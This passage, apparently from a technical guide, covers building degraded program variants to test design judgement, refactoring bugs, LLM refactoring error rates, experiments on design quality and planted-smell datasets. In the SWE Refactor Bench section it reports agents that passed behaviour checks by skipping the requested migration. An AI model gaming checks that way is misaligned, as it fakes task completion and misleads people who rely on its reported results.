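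A tester who makes variants from an editor's menu depends on the refactoring engine that carries out the changes. To test these engines, Soares and colleagues generated small Java programs from a few classes, fields and methods, refactored each one automatically and ran SafeRefactor on the result. They tested 29 refactorings in Eclipse, NetBeans and a research tool called JRRT, with a total of 153,444 transformations. They found 57 bugs that broke compilation and 63 that changed behaviour. JRRT's developers had used formal techniques to make it more correct, yet one version had 13 of the behavioural bugs and the next had 10. The generated programs concentrate on awkward cases such as overridden methods, so these counts don't give a failure rate for everyday code.

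SafeRefactor can miss a change in behaviour, because its tests reach a changed method only if a method that exists in both versions of the program calls it. For Eclipse's class renaming, the tests ran on average only 54% of the statements in the refactored programs, although most of those programs had fewer than 15 lines.

JRRT's developers also declined four of the bug reports because they defined correctness differently. SafeRefactor assumes that outside code may call any public method, while JRRT assumes that the program and its test suite already contain every call that matters. Under the second assumption, moving `m` is safe as long as nothing calls `test` on a B. Whether a degraded variant counts as behaving the same therefore depends on which methods the tester includes in the public interface.

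### From compiling to proof

Generated tests belong in the middle of a ladder of checks, which runs roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Names and types fit together | Any wrong value, such as 2 instead of 1 |
| Existing tests | The variant handles the cases its developers thought of | Any other case |
| Coverage of the changed lines | The tests ran the new code | A wrong result on inputs the tests didn't use |
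| Generated tests on both versions | The versions agree on perhaps thousands of inputs | Rare inputs, and effects that the comparison ignores |
| Formal proof | The versions agree on all inputs that the proof covers | Anything outside its assumptions |

The shop program shows why coverage isn't enough. In the duplicated variant, a coverage report would show that no test runs `refund`. But if the slightly different discount formula, `goods * 90 // 100`, is in `quote`, the only test runs the faulty line and still passes.

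Generated tests need a clear rule about what to compare. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, compare return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible changes of state. The shop's methods only read the database and print nothing, so here it is enough to compare return values and exceptions:

```python
import random, sqlite3
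import original, variant      # the two versions of the shop

def observe(shop, items):
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE lines (order_id, unit_pence, qty)")
    db.executemany("INSERT INTO lines VALUES (7, ?, ?)", items)
    service = shop.make_service(db)
    seen = []
    for method in (service.quote, service.invoice, service.refund):
        try:
            seen.append(method(7))
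        except Exception as error:
            seen.append(type(error).__name__)
    return seen

for _ in range(2000):
    items = [(random.randint(1, 9999), random.randint(1, 5))
             for _ in range(random.randint(0, 4))]
    assert observe(original, items) == observe(variant, items)
```

If the different formula is in `refund`, this loop will find the bug almost immediately, because any order above 3,000p exposes it unless the goods total is a multiple of ten. The earlier `>= 3000` bug is much harder to catch, because only a total of exactly 3,000p exposes it. If totals were spread evenly from 0 to 99,999p, 2,000 random orders would have about a 2% chance of including that total. The tester should therefore add orders at and just either side of every threshold in the code.

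It is also practical to prove that a function this small gives the same results after a change. The original subtracts `goods * 10 // 100`. Ten hundredths of a number equals a tenth of it before rounding, so `goods - goods // 10` gives the same answer for every whole number, and a tester could safely use it in one of the copies.

Proving that behaviour is unchanged is much harder for whole programs. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) describes it as extremely difficult, if not unfeasible, for languages as complex as Java. One compromise is to prove an operator safe once, under narrow conditions, as Naumovich and colleagues did for merging simple classes. The tool that applies the operator can still have bugs, so its output needs testing.

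Some differences can get past most of these checks:

- **Timing.** A comparison of return values won't notice extra database queries or the delay they cause.
- **Exceptions.** Gheyi and colleagues describe a program that read the first element of a list only when a condition was true. IntelliJ, another editor, moved that code into a new method and passed the element as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before the call, so the program now crashed whenever the list was empty. A test with a full list would have passed.
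- **Concurrency.** Suppose a god class keeps the current order's total in a field instead of a local variable. It works for one call at a time, but two simultaneous calls could give one customer the other's price. SafeRefactor handles only sequential programs.
- **Reflection.** Some programs look up classes by name while running. If a settings file names `PriceCalculator` and the variant has merged that class away, the program compiles and then fails when it reads the file.

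A language model can search for differences too. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty refactorings from bug reports about Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ. Of these, 185 broke compilation and 41 changed behaviour. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported a change in behaviour, it had to write a test that gave different outcomes on the two versions. It was right on 93.8% of cases at the first attempt, including 38 of the 41 changes in behaviour. But every case contained a fault, so the study could not measure false alarms. The original programs were also short, with none longer than 28 lines. A tester can confirm a reported difference by running the model's test, but has no such check when the model reports that behaviour is the same. Wrongly reporting no change was its most common mistake on the 41 behavioural cases.

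### Tests tied to the old structure

Tests can also fail on a variant whose users would notice no difference, as `test_discount_alone` did on the tightly coupled shop.

*Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?* (Kashiwa, Shimizu and colleagues) measured how often refactoring breaks tests in eight Java projects. The researchers took the tests from just before each refactoring and ran them on the refactored code, covering 615,196 test methods. Only 2.5% of the refactoring operations broke any tests, often by changing a method's signature so that the tests no longer compiled. Adding a parameter or changing a return type seldom broke tests, but when it did, the repair took 4 to 12 lines. Degraded variants probably break tests more often, because the study measured the effect of one refactoring at a time, while building a god class moves many methods and changes constructors.

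The cleanest solution is to test only through the public interface. The loop above calls `make_service` and three public methods, so it runs unchanged on all four variants of the shop. For their behavioural cases, Gheyi and colleagues likewise run the same test on both versions.

If a project has few tests at that level, the tester may have to adapt the others. Soares and colleagues point out that this weakens the check, because the two versions are no longer run against the same tests. For example, the tester could repair `test_discount_alone` by removing the tax object and changing the expected price from 3,600p to 4,320p. The test would pass, but it would no longer check the discount separately from the tax. Copying the expected price from the variant's output would be worse, because the test would then pass even if that price were wrong.

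Mutation testing can show how much worse a test suite has become at catching faults after being adapted, and *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (2015) proposes it for this purpose. The tester plants the same small faults in both versions of the code, then runs the old tests on the original and the adapted tests on the variant. If the old tests catch 40 faults and the adapted ones catch 31, the adapted suite is weaker, and the tester can see which faults it now misses.

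### How often language models break behaviour

Making hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so testers may ask a language model to write the variants. SmellBench, for example, uses a coding agent to plant the flaws. The error rates available from other studies are mostly for models asked to improve code or move it to new technology.

Early figures for introduced bugs were fairly low. Saad and colleagues report that in Liu and colleagues' study of 180 real refactorings, 7.4% of ChatGPT's solutions and 6.6% of Gemini's introduced bugs, including syntax errors. Later studies with stricter checks or larger tasks found more failures.

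In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each result and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 3,538 refactorings that compiled and didn't time out, 933 (26%) changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. These models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

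The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or 22%. Having more tests didn't help much. The tests missed 22.4% in the dataset with about 21 tests per problem and 21.7% in the one with three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code.

Error rates also depend on the kind of change. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) reports that replacing nested conditions with early exits caused far more new test failures than other refactorings, an average of 3.4 with GPT-4o-mini. An overall average would hide a problem like this, so a tester should count failures separately for each degradation operator.

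*RefactorPlatform* (2026) ran a trial of 100 tasks on whole repositories, in which the best setup passed 86% of the time. Its checks for Java include whether the requested refactoring took place, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the behaviour changed.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much harder task, moving entire projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software did. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the move and passed every fixed test, with over 6,000 checks per project on average. Six other agents then had an hour each to find a difference and prove it with a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version. They found differences in 60 of the 88. This failure rate doesn't carry over to degraded variants, because merging two classes is far less risky than rewriting a C library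 in Rust. But the method is still useful for checking them, because an agent that is trying to break a variant may think of inputs that neither the developers nor a random generator would try.

Hong and colleagues also found 30 attempts that preserved behaviour by skipping the migration. Similarly, a model asked to plant a god class could return the original program, which would pass any behaviour test, so the tester must separately check that the flaw is there. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses automated refactoring detectors, as well as compilation and tests, to make a similar check for 1,099 refactorings made by developers.

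### A few bad pairs in 300

Suppose a tester has a model write 300 variants and replaces any that fail the existing tests until all 300 pass. Dristi and Dwyer's results give a rough idea of how many hidden bugs would remain. They found no difference in behaviour in 2,605 refactorings, and the existing tests missed bugs in another 202. If all 2,605 passed the existing tests, the 202 would make up 7.2% of the 2,807 passing refactorings. At that rate, about 22 of the 300 variants would contain a hidden bug. Even if the rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 are free of hidden bugs would be about 5%.

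An LLM judge that can't assess design but always notices bugs would prefer the original in all 22 faulty pairs and guess in the other 278, so it would pick the original about 161 times, or 54% of the time. A judge that only guessed would score at least that high about one time in ten, so the bugs wouldn't make this judge look very skilled overall.

The danger is greater if the bugs are concentrated in one type of flaw. Suppose the 300 pairs cover the four flaws equally, and all 22 bugs are among the 75 god classes because creating a god class moves the most code. The same judge would then prefer the original in about 65% of the god-class pairs. Guessing would score that high only about once in a hundred tries, so the tester would probably conclude, wrongly, that the judge can recognise god classes.

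Checking a sample of the pairs more closely gives limited reassurance. If the tester examines 60 random pairs and finds no bugs, as many as 5% of the 300 pairs, or 15, could still have them. Running generated tests on all 300 is safer.

However, discarding the pairs that fail can bias the set. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, models broke 32% of the full programs but only 22% to 25% of the single functions. If degraded variants follow the same pattern, discarding failures would leave too many simple programs, in which design matters least. Testers should repair faulty variants where possible and report how many they discarded for each flaw.

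## Good and bad versions of the same system given to programmers

A variant that passes every behaviour check may still not be a worse design than the original. By 1999, researchers were giving programmers paired designs and asking for the same changes to each, to find out whether textbook design advice was any good.

Briand, Bunse and Daly (2001), in *A controlled experiment for evaluating quality guidelines*, compared object-oriented designs that followed principles from Coad and Yourdon's textbooks, such as low coupling, high cohesion and simple classes, with designs that broke them. The designs that followed the principles were easier to maintain, as an earlier study had also found. In a Fraunhofer Institute report, Briand and colleagues call their results preliminary. They think the results very likely hold only for programmers with little object-oriented training and experience, though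 they note that such programmers are common on maintenance projects.

On that evidence alone, a tester might let the principles decide which version to label "worse". The next experiments make that hard to defend.

### A coffee machine with two designs

In *Assessing the Changeability of two Object-Oriented Design Alternatives*, Arisholm, Sjøberg and Jørgensen (2001) compared two designs of a coffee vending machine. By Coad and Yourdon's principles, one was good and the other, called the "mainframe" design, was bad. In *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*, Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) then had 99 professional consultants, hired for a day, and 59 students each change one of two Java versions.

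The versions differ in where decisions are made. In the centralised version, a single class, `FrontPanel`, holds the price, ingredients and preparation steps for every drink, as well as the code that communicates with the dispensers. In the delegated version, `FrontPanel` handles the selection and payment, then passes the drink-making to a `Product` object. The product holds its price and recipe, and the recipe makes the dispensers release the ingredients in order. The centralised version has seven classes and the delegated one has twelve.

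Expert opinion firmly favoured delegation. Arisholm quotes two design specialists in the lecture slides *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*. Rebecca Wirfs-Brock felt that delegated control was object design at its best and that centralised control was a procedural solution in disguise. Alistair Cockburn found the delegated coffee-machine design robust to change, and warned that even a typo in the centralised version's main class could damage many modules.

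The pair was fairly well matched. Wang and Arisholm, who reused it in *The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software* (2007), describe a program of about 400 lines, with similar coding style, naming and amount of comments in both versions. Both groups worked to the same specifications, so correct solutions to the first three changes would leave two machines that did exactly the same things. The versions differ in their number of classes, so they aren't strictly a minimal pair, but delegation is hard to achieve without extra classes.

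Arisholm and Sjøberg assigned people to the versions at random within each level of experience, 78 to the centralised one and 80 to the delegated one. Everyone first made the same change to an unrelated program for a bank teller machine, which gave a measure of individual skill. Then came four changes to the coffee machine, each building on the last:

1. Add a coin-return button.
2. Add bouillon to the menu.
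3. Check that all the ingredients for the chosen drink are available.
4. Let customers make up their own drink from the available ingredients.

The senior consultants took less time with the delegated version. The junior consultants and undergraduates had serious problems understanding it and did far better with the centralised one. According to Arisholm's slides, the delegated version took more time and led to more defects on average, and only the seniors seemed to have the skill to benefit from it.

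Wang and Arisholm reused the results of the 59 students and added 66 from another university, who made the first three changes in reverse order, starting with the hardest. They counted a solution as correct if it had no serious logical errors, which they judged by running test cases and reading the code. After adjustment for skill, 69% of the original students got the fourth change right on the centralised version and 25% on the delegated one. Among the added students, 18% and 8% did.

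Among students who succeeded, the time taken did not differ significantly between the designs, so an experimenter who timed only correct solutions would have concluded that the design made no difference. The results also depended on the choice of task. Over the first three changes, the gap in correctness was about 16 percentage points and could have been chance.

Arisholm's explanation is that novices understand a program by tracing it step by step in their heads, and the delegated version is harder to trace. To learn how the machine makes a coffee, a reader has to go from the front panel to the product, then to the recipe, then to the dispensers. In the centralised version, most of that logic is in one class.

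A tester who labelled the centralised version "worse" would have the support of the design principles and two respected designers, but that version would be the better one for a junior consultant. The tester would also mark an LLM judge wrong for preferring the centralised version, even though it suited many of the people in the experiment.

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Briand and colleagues also expected their results to apply to inexperienced programmers, and theirs pointed the other way. Perhaps a design can break the same principles by being either tangled or simple and central, and only the tangled kind troubles novices. Arisholm lists thorough diagrams and programming in pairs as ways to make the delegated version easier for novices, so the size of the gap also depends partly on the documentation and how people work. Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A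 Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, compared programs written with and without design patterns and similarly found that patterns are neither good nor bad in general, but have to suit the problem and the people.

### Blobs and spaghetti in real systems

Four hundred lines is so little code that a reader can hold much of it in mind whatever the design. *A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code* (Politowski, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) used six open-source Java systems of roughly 22,000 to 487,000 lines to study two anti-patterns, which are poor solutions to common design problems. A Blob is similar to a god class, in that one class does most of the processing and the classes around it mainly hold data. Spaghetti Code consists of a few objects with very long methods that run through a single process in many stages.

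They made each pair by cleaning up bad code, where a tester with a degradation operator would start from good code:

1. A detection tool found classes that looked like Blobs or Spaghetti Code, and the researchers confirmed them by hand.
2. The researchers picked the classes behind one feature, about 75 on average, and supplied the rest of the system in compiled form.
3. They refactored away every other anti-pattern, which left two Blobs or two cases of Spaghetti Code.
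4. They refactored a copy again to remove those two as well. A Blob, for example, became several smaller classes.

The flaws are real, so no reader can spot them as planted. But the researchers who edited the clean version wanted it to be clean. If they also improved a few names, the measured effect of removing the Blob would include the effect of the better names. Politowski and colleagues report that the code still compiled and worked, but they don't describe a test that compared the outputs of the two versions. A small bug would matter less here than in most studies, because the participants only answered questions about the code.

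Politowski and colleagues extended earlier experiments by Abbes and colleagues in Montréal, which had 24 people each. The earlier experiments found no significant effect from one Blob or from one case of Spaghetti Code, but they did find a significant effect when the same code had both. Politowski and colleagues added 30 students at Carleton University in Ottawa and 79 at the University of Basilicata in Italy, and tested code with two Blobs or two cases of Spaghetti Code. With the Montréal data, the combined results cover 133 people and 372 tasks.

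Each student worked on one system with the anti-pattern and a different system without it. The questions asked, for instance, where the program calls a certain method, or how two classes are related. Students also rated their effort on a standard workload scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the two new groups together:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Correct answers | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
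| No Blob | 155.1 | 60.3% | 52.6 |
| Two Blobs | 234.5 | 38.3% | 62.4 |
| No Spaghetti Code | 184.5 | 52.8% | 55.6 |
| Two cases of Spaghetti Code | 257.5 | 27.5% | 65.4 |

Politowski and colleagues state that Blobs made tasks 33.85% slower and Spaghetti Code made them 39.50% slower, and conclude that Spaghetti Code does slightly more harm. But they divided the extra time by the slower average for Blobs and by the faster average for Spaghetti Code. Calculated the second way, Blobs added 51% to the time and Spaghetti Code added 40%, so Blobs slowed tasks more. Spaghetti Code still reduced correct answers slightly more.

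The effect also varied by university, which the averages don't show. At Carleton, students did clearly worse on all three measures when the anti-patterns were present. In Italy, there was little difference, and students even reported slightly less effort with Spaghetti Code. The Italian students, most of them third-year undergraduates, rated their skills in software engineering and the Eclipse editor lower than the Carleton students did, although their Java ratings were similar. Politowski and colleagues suggest that clean code mainly helps people who are skilled enough to use it. That fits the results for the senior consultants and the delegated coffee machine. But this comparison alone is weak evidence, because the two groups also differed in university, country and stage of study, and the students rated their own skills.

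The experiments don't support the idea that one Blob is harmless but two are harmful. The single-Blob experiment used different systems and different people, and with 24 participants it could have missed a small or moderate effect. The Italian students had two Blobs and seemed barely affected.

File size may also explain some of the harm blamed on smells. Politowski and colleagues cite a study by Sjøberg and others in which six hired developers modified 298 Java files across four systems. Once the analysis allowed for file size, smells had no consistent effect on the effort needed. A tester whose god class is also the longest file in the repository can't separate the effect of the smell from the effect of size.

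### How far developers agree about smells

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so most collections of smelly code rely on people's opinions instead. Those opinions are more useful if developers agree with them.

In *MLCQ*, Madeyski and Lewowski collected 14,739 reviews of 4,770 Java classes and methods from 26 developers with industrial experience. The reviewers graded four smells as critical, major, minor or absent: Blob, Data Class (a class that does little except hold data), Feature Envy and Long Method. Madeyski and Lewowski gave them no definitions because they wanted to learn what working developers mean by these terms. More than 77% of the reviews reported no smell. Reviewers rated Blob critical in 127 of its 4,019 reviews, major in 312 and minor in 535.

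In the last phase, developers rechecked samples in which someone had reported a smell, if there was only one review or if two reviews gave different grades. Classes needed more of these rechecks than methods because reviewers agreed less about them. This is a problem for a tester who plants god classes, since that smell affects whole classes. Nobody rechecked the samples marked clean, so any smell the first reviewer missed is still labelled "none" in the data.

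Nandani, Saad and Sharma (2022), in *DACOS*, went looking for the disputed cases. They first showed unfiltered snippets of Java to 110 graduate students and gathered 17,869 verdicts, this time with definitions supplied. From these they worked out, for each smell, the range of a metric in which a verdict might go either way:

| Smell | Metric | Disputed range |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Method | Cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) | 4 to 7 |
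| Long Parameter List | Number of parameters | 3 to 6 |
| Multifaceted Abstraction | Lack of cohesion among methods | 0.4 to 0.8 |

More than 80 volunteers then judged 5,192 snippets from inside these ranges, with two verdicts for each. Nandani and colleagues used the metric alone to label another 207,605 snippets outside the ranges as definitely smelly or definitely fine.

The ranges cover quite ordinary code, such as a method with five parameters, and two competent people can disagree about whether such a method has a flaw. A mildly degraded variant will often be just as debatable, so its label will depend on who reviewed it. Nandani and colleagues accept that the two verdicts on a snippet may contradict each other and plan to collect a third. Neither they nor Madeyski and Lewowski report an overall rate of agreement, so it isn't clear how serious the problem is. Politowski and colleagues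 cite a literature review by Santos and others that found low agreement among people detecting smells. A mismatch between an LLM judge and a single developer's label is therefore weak evidence against the judge.

### When a tester may call a variant worse

There are three possible grounds for the label, and each supports a different claim.

**The variant breaks a rule.** A tool can check this for every pair in a large set, and another tester can repeat the check. The tester can then say that the variant has three copies of the discount, or that a class scores 0.9 for lack of cohesion. Whether anyone would find the code harder to work with is a separate question, as the coffee machine example showed.

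Reviewers' preference for the original is better evidence that the altered version is worse if several people judge each pair without knowing which version came first. The tester should publish how the votes split and record how experienced the reviewers are. Wirfs-Brock and Cockburn correctly predicted what would suit senior consultants, but a panel of only people like them would not have revealed the trouble that juniors later had.

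Greater difficulty in changing a variant is the strongest evidence that it is worse, because it measures the harm directly. The claim has to name the people and the change, for example that students more often fail to add a make-your-own-drink option. The tester should count failed attempts as well as time, because the coffee machine's design affected only the correctness of students' work. Questions about the code, like those Politowski and colleagues asked, are a reasonable substitute when it isn't practical to have people make the changes, but someone who answers slowly might still make the change correctly.

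The obstacle is the number of programmers needed. A difference in success rates as large as 69% versus 25% would usually show up with about 20 programmers on each version. If the flaw only lowered the success rate from 60% to 50%, the tester would need nearly 400 on each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Few projects could pay for that once, let alone for hundreds of pairs of versions. Coding agents are much easier to obtain, but a design that slows people down may not slow agents down, and vice versa.

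A workable compromise is to measure how much work a change takes on a few pairs for each degradation operator, have reviewers judge a larger sample, and check the rule on every pair. Each pair's label should then include which of these methods it is based on. In the shop program, the duplicated discount can reasonably be called worse without an experiment, because changing the threshold takes three times as many edits. The 21-line merged class breaks a rule, but the case for calling it worse is much weaker, because a junior programmer might well find it easier to change.

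## Planted flaws for training and testing detection tools

Training and testing a tool that finds bad design takes thousands of examples, more than a panel of developers can label in a reasonable time. Several groups have therefore written programs that plant a flaw in existing code and record its location, which produces labels with almost no effort. These labels can be wrong, because a transformation that usually harms a design sometimes leaves it no worse.

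### Copied code as a test for clone detectors

A clone is a piece of code that closely resembles another, usually because a programmer copied and pasted it. Someone can estimate a clone detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, by checking a sample of the reports. Recall, the share of all clones that the detector finds, is harder to measure because someone must first find every clone. Even Cook, a small program with 1,244 functions, has over 770,000 pairs of functions to compare. For a well-known benchmark, Bellon and colleagues checked only candidate clones reported by at least one of six detectors, and checking 2% of these took 77 hours. The benchmark could not include any clone that all six detectors missed.

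Roy and Cordy (2009), in *A Mutation/Injection-Based Automatic Framework for Evaluating Code Clone Detection Tools*, planted the clones instead. Their prototype could test only versions of their own detector, NiCad. Svajlenko and Roy, in *The Mutation and Injection Framework*, turned it into a system that can test most detectors for Java, C or C#. It works like this:

1. Choose a random function, or a random block of code between braces, from a large collection such as Java's standard library.
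2. Copy it and make one small random change to the copy.
3. Insert the original and the altered copy into two different files of another program.
4. Run the detector and record whether it reports the pair.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy of the program each time, so that no program contains more than one planted clone.

The change in step 2 comes from one of 15 operators, which imitate the edits that programmers make to pasted code. Researchers sort clones into four types by how the two pieces differ, and the operators cover three of these types. The last column shows a possible change to a copy of the shop's discount rule.

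| Clone type | What differs | Operators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Layout and comments | Six: add or remove a space or a line break; add either of two kinds of comment | The copy gains a comment |
| Type 2 | Names and fixed values | Four: rename a variable everywhere or in one place; change a number or a piece of text | `3000` becomes `5000` |
| Type 3 | Some of the statements | Five: add or delete a parameter; insert or delete a line; put a line inside an `if` | The line that subtracts the discount disappears |
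| Type 4 | All the code, though it does the same job | None | The copy looks the discount up in a table |

With n fragments, m operators and i places to insert each pair, the framework produces nmi altered programs. For program k, the detector's score u is 1 if it reports a pair that covers both planted pieces, including the altered line, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the average score:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{nmi}\sum_{k=1}^{nmi} u_k$$

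Averaging the results for a single operator shows how well the detector handles one kind of edit. Svajlenko and Roy used 250 fragments, 15 operators and 10 places, which gave 37,500 programs. They did this for functions and for blocks in each of the three languages, and tested ten detectors.

The scores for single operators exposed some previously unnoticed faults. CPD, a detector advertised as ignoring differences in fixed values in Java, found none of the clones in which a number had changed. CtCompare handled every kind of comment in Java but missed every C clone with a comment at the end of a line. CCFinderX found 91% of Java function clones when the copy renamed a variable throughout, but only 22% when it renamed a single occurrence. Deckard's score also depended on the clone's location, falling from about 90% for most kinds of C block clone in an almost empty program to about 60% in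 a real one.

NiCad and another detector, SourcererCC, found at least 97% of every kind of clone. Roy helped develop both, so a test by someone else would be more convincing. On Bellon's benchmark, NiCad's recall for Java is only 54% to 67%, depending on the clone type. Svajlenko and Roy mostly blame the benchmark, partly because it includes clones that begin or end in the middle of a function, and NiCad doesn't look for those.

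The framework checks that the edited files are syntactically valid, but it never runs the altered program. Often the program couldn't run, because an inserted function may refer to variables and types that its new program doesn't have, which can prevent compilation. This doesn't affect most clone detectors, since they only analyze the text.

This would matter to a tester who wants degraded variants that behave like the original program. An inserted function has no callers, so if the program compiled, it would normally behave as before, but only because the new code never runs. An inserted block would run as part of the existing block that contains it, with unpredictable results. The copy also needn't do what its original does. For example, a copy of the discount rule with a threshold of 5,000p is a valid Type 2 clone, but it produces different prices.

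Nobody has to maintain an inserted function either, because nothing calls it. It can go out of date without harm, unlike the three copies of the discount in the shop program. So the framework plants similar text, which clone detectors search for, but not duplicated logic that a maintainer would have to keep consistent. Copies need that maintenance only if the program uses them, as it does after a shared method is inlined.

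The most artificial clones come from an operator added later, which inserts up to 20 consecutive lines from unrelated Java projects into the copy. In one published example, a method that logs a warning gains six lines, including one that removes a listener from a `dummyAction` that the method never defines. Tests with these clones still revealed differences between detectors. NiCad and SourcererCC did better when the inserted gap was small, while only CCAligner, which Svajlenko and Roy had helped to design for large gaps, kept its recall as the gap grew.

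### Moving code to the wrong place

Hui Liu, Jin and colleagues planted flaws for a different purpose, to train neural networks to find smells. In *Deep Learning Based Code Smell Detection* (2021), they called their technique smell-introducing refactoring. It covers four smells:

- For feature envy, it moves a method out of its class and into another.
- For a long method, it inlines other methods into the one that calls them.
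- For a large class, it merges classes.
- For a misplaced class, it moves a class into a package (a named group of related classes) where it doesn't belong.

In the shop program, feature envy could come from moving `goods_total` out of the repository and into the service:

```python
# after, in OrderService
    def goods_total(self, order_id):
        rows = self.orders.db.execute(
            "SELECT unit_pence, qty FROM lines WHERE order_id = ?", (order_id,))
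        return sum(unit * qty for unit, qty in rows)
```

The method now uses the repository's database connection through `self.orders` and uses nothing else of the service's, so it shows feature envy toward its old class.

Moving `discounted` from `PriceCalculator` into the service instead would not create feature envy, because the method uses only the number passed to it. One could still argue that the move hurts cohesion, since a pricing rule doesn't belong in the service. A program that moves methods at random and labels every result "feature envy" would mislabel this one.

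The selection rules make such errors likely. *How to Improve Deep Learning for Software Analytics* (Yedida and Menzies, 2022) reports that Hui Liu's team listed the possible transformations in well-designed applications and used a random sample of them as smelly examples. For clean examples, the team used random methods or classes, which assumes that everything in a good project is already in the right place. In *SACS*, Zhang and Kishi (2026) object to both choices, because a planted smell may not be a real one and even a good project contains some bad code.

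To keep behaviour unchanged, the team relied on the automatic corrections that programming editors make when they refactor. These are convenient but not entirely safe, because Soares and colleagues found dozens of bugs in such editors that change what the code does. A rare bug does little damage to training data but would matter more in a test of design judgement.

Yedida and Menzies list ten applications from this collection, with between 59,036 and 80,984 samples each. The largest figure is for JUnit, which has only 866 methods, and the smallest is for Weka, which has 20,182. Each figure therefore probably counts the samples from the other nine applications, which would be the training data when that application was used for testing. The whole collection would then hold about 81,000 samples, rather than the roughly 730,000 that the figures add up to.

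Networks detect these planted smells extremely well. Yedida and Menzies used a simple kind of network from the 1980s with a new way of balancing the training data. It reached an AUC above 99% for feature envy on all ten applications and for misplaced classes on eight of them. An AUC of 99% means that the network scores a randomly chosen smelly sample higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time.

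A score that high might mean that the network has learned to recognise feature envy, or that random moves are easy to spot. A random move can put a method for parsing web pages into a class for printer settings, where even its name looks out of place. A real programmer who puts a method in the wrong class usually has some reason for thinking it belongs there.

### Planting first and sorting afterwards

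Zhang and Kishi tried to keep the speed of automatic planting while removing some of the bad labels. Their dataset, SACS, covers long methods, large classes and feature envy in Java. They planted flaws in ten open-source projects by these rules:

- **Long method.** Find a method that calls another, and copy the second method's statements into the first. The call can be a statement by itself, supply the value of a variable, or form part of a longer expression.
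- **Large class.** Merge a parent class into its child, or merge a class into another that uses it as a field.
- **Feature envy.** Move a method to its class's parent if it uses none of the fields that are unique to its own class. Otherwise, move it to a class whose data it uses or to the class of one of its parameters.

The rules for planting feature envy could easily improve a design instead of making it worse. If a method mostly uses another class's data, moving it to that class is the standard fix for feature envy. Moving a method up to a parent class may well improve the design too, since this is a normal way to share it with other child classes.

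The next step is meant to catch such cases. Zhang and Kishi measured every altered sample and every original, and set two thresholds for each smell:

| Smell | Metric | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long method | Lines of code | 15 | 30 |
| Large class | Lines of code | 70 | 130 |
| | Number of methods | 7 | 10 |
| | Number of fields | 5 | 10 |
| Feature envy | Uses of other classes' data or methods | 2 | 5 |

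An original below the low threshold goes into the dataset as clean, and an altered sample above the high threshold goes in as smelly. For large classes, all three metrics have to agree. A developer reviews everything else. For example, if a 12-line method absorbs a 25-line one, the original counts as clean and the merged method, at well over 30 lines, counts as smelly, both without review. The shop's 21-line merged class would go to a reviewer.

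Three Java developers, each with more than eight years' experience, reviewed the training data. They had a list of questions for each smell, such as whether a class has too many responsibilities. If they judged a sample smelly, they also marked how to fix it, for instance which lines to extract from a long method. Zhang and Kishi did not have the reviewers check each other's work because it would have taken too long. As a result, there is no figure for how much the reviewers agreed, and Zhang and Kishi accept that some inconsistency was unavoidable.

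SACS has over 10,000 samples for each smell, but most of them are clean:

| | Long method | Large class | Feature envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelly samples | 5,120 | 3,376 | 4,726 |
| Clean samples | 49,991 | 9,722 | 12,578 |
| Smelly samples in the training set | 4,298 | 3,119 | 4,253 |
| Smelly samples in the test set | 822 | 257 | 473 |

Under the sorting rules, every clean long-method sample accepted without review has fewer than 15 lines and every smelly one has more than 30, so a detector that simply counted lines and drew the boundary at 20 would classify them all correctly. A detector could learn more than that only from the reviewed samples, and Zhang and Kishi don't report how many there are. The automatic labels are more consistent than those from random planting because the rules reduce "smelly" to "big", or in the case of feature envy to "uses other classes a lot".

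The test set is a better guide to real performance. It comes from six other projects, in which Zhang and Kishi planted no flaws and had people check every method and class. About 6% of the samples for long methods were smelly, compared with half of the training set.

### Planted examples against real ones

*Deep Learning Based Feature Envy Detection Boosted by Real-World Examples* (2023), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, directly tested whether planted smells are a good substitute for natural ones. The doubts about smell-introducing refactoring came partly from Hui Liu, a coauthor of the paper and one of the technique's inventors.

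Liu and colleagues looked for real feature envy among methods that developers had moved. A tool called RefactoringMiner compared successive versions of the 500 most popular Java projects on GitHub and reported 30,599 apparent moves. Many had nothing to do with feature envy. For instance, when a developer moves a whole class to another package, the tool may report every method in it as moved. In a sample that three developers checked, 44% of the reports were irrelevant or mistaken. Liu and colleagues removed most such reports with a few fixed rules and a decision tree trained on 600 hand-labelled cases, which left 14,209 real examples.

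They then trained the same neural network on different sets of smelly examples. One set, made by moving methods at random in the same 500 projects, was as large as the filtered set of real examples. Both sets were paired with the same clean examples. They used each trained network to search five other Java projects for feature envy, and three developers judged its reports.

| Smelly examples used for training | Methods reported | Confirmed by developers | Precision |
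|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 49 | 25 | 51% |
| Real, unfiltered | 52 | 28 | 54% |
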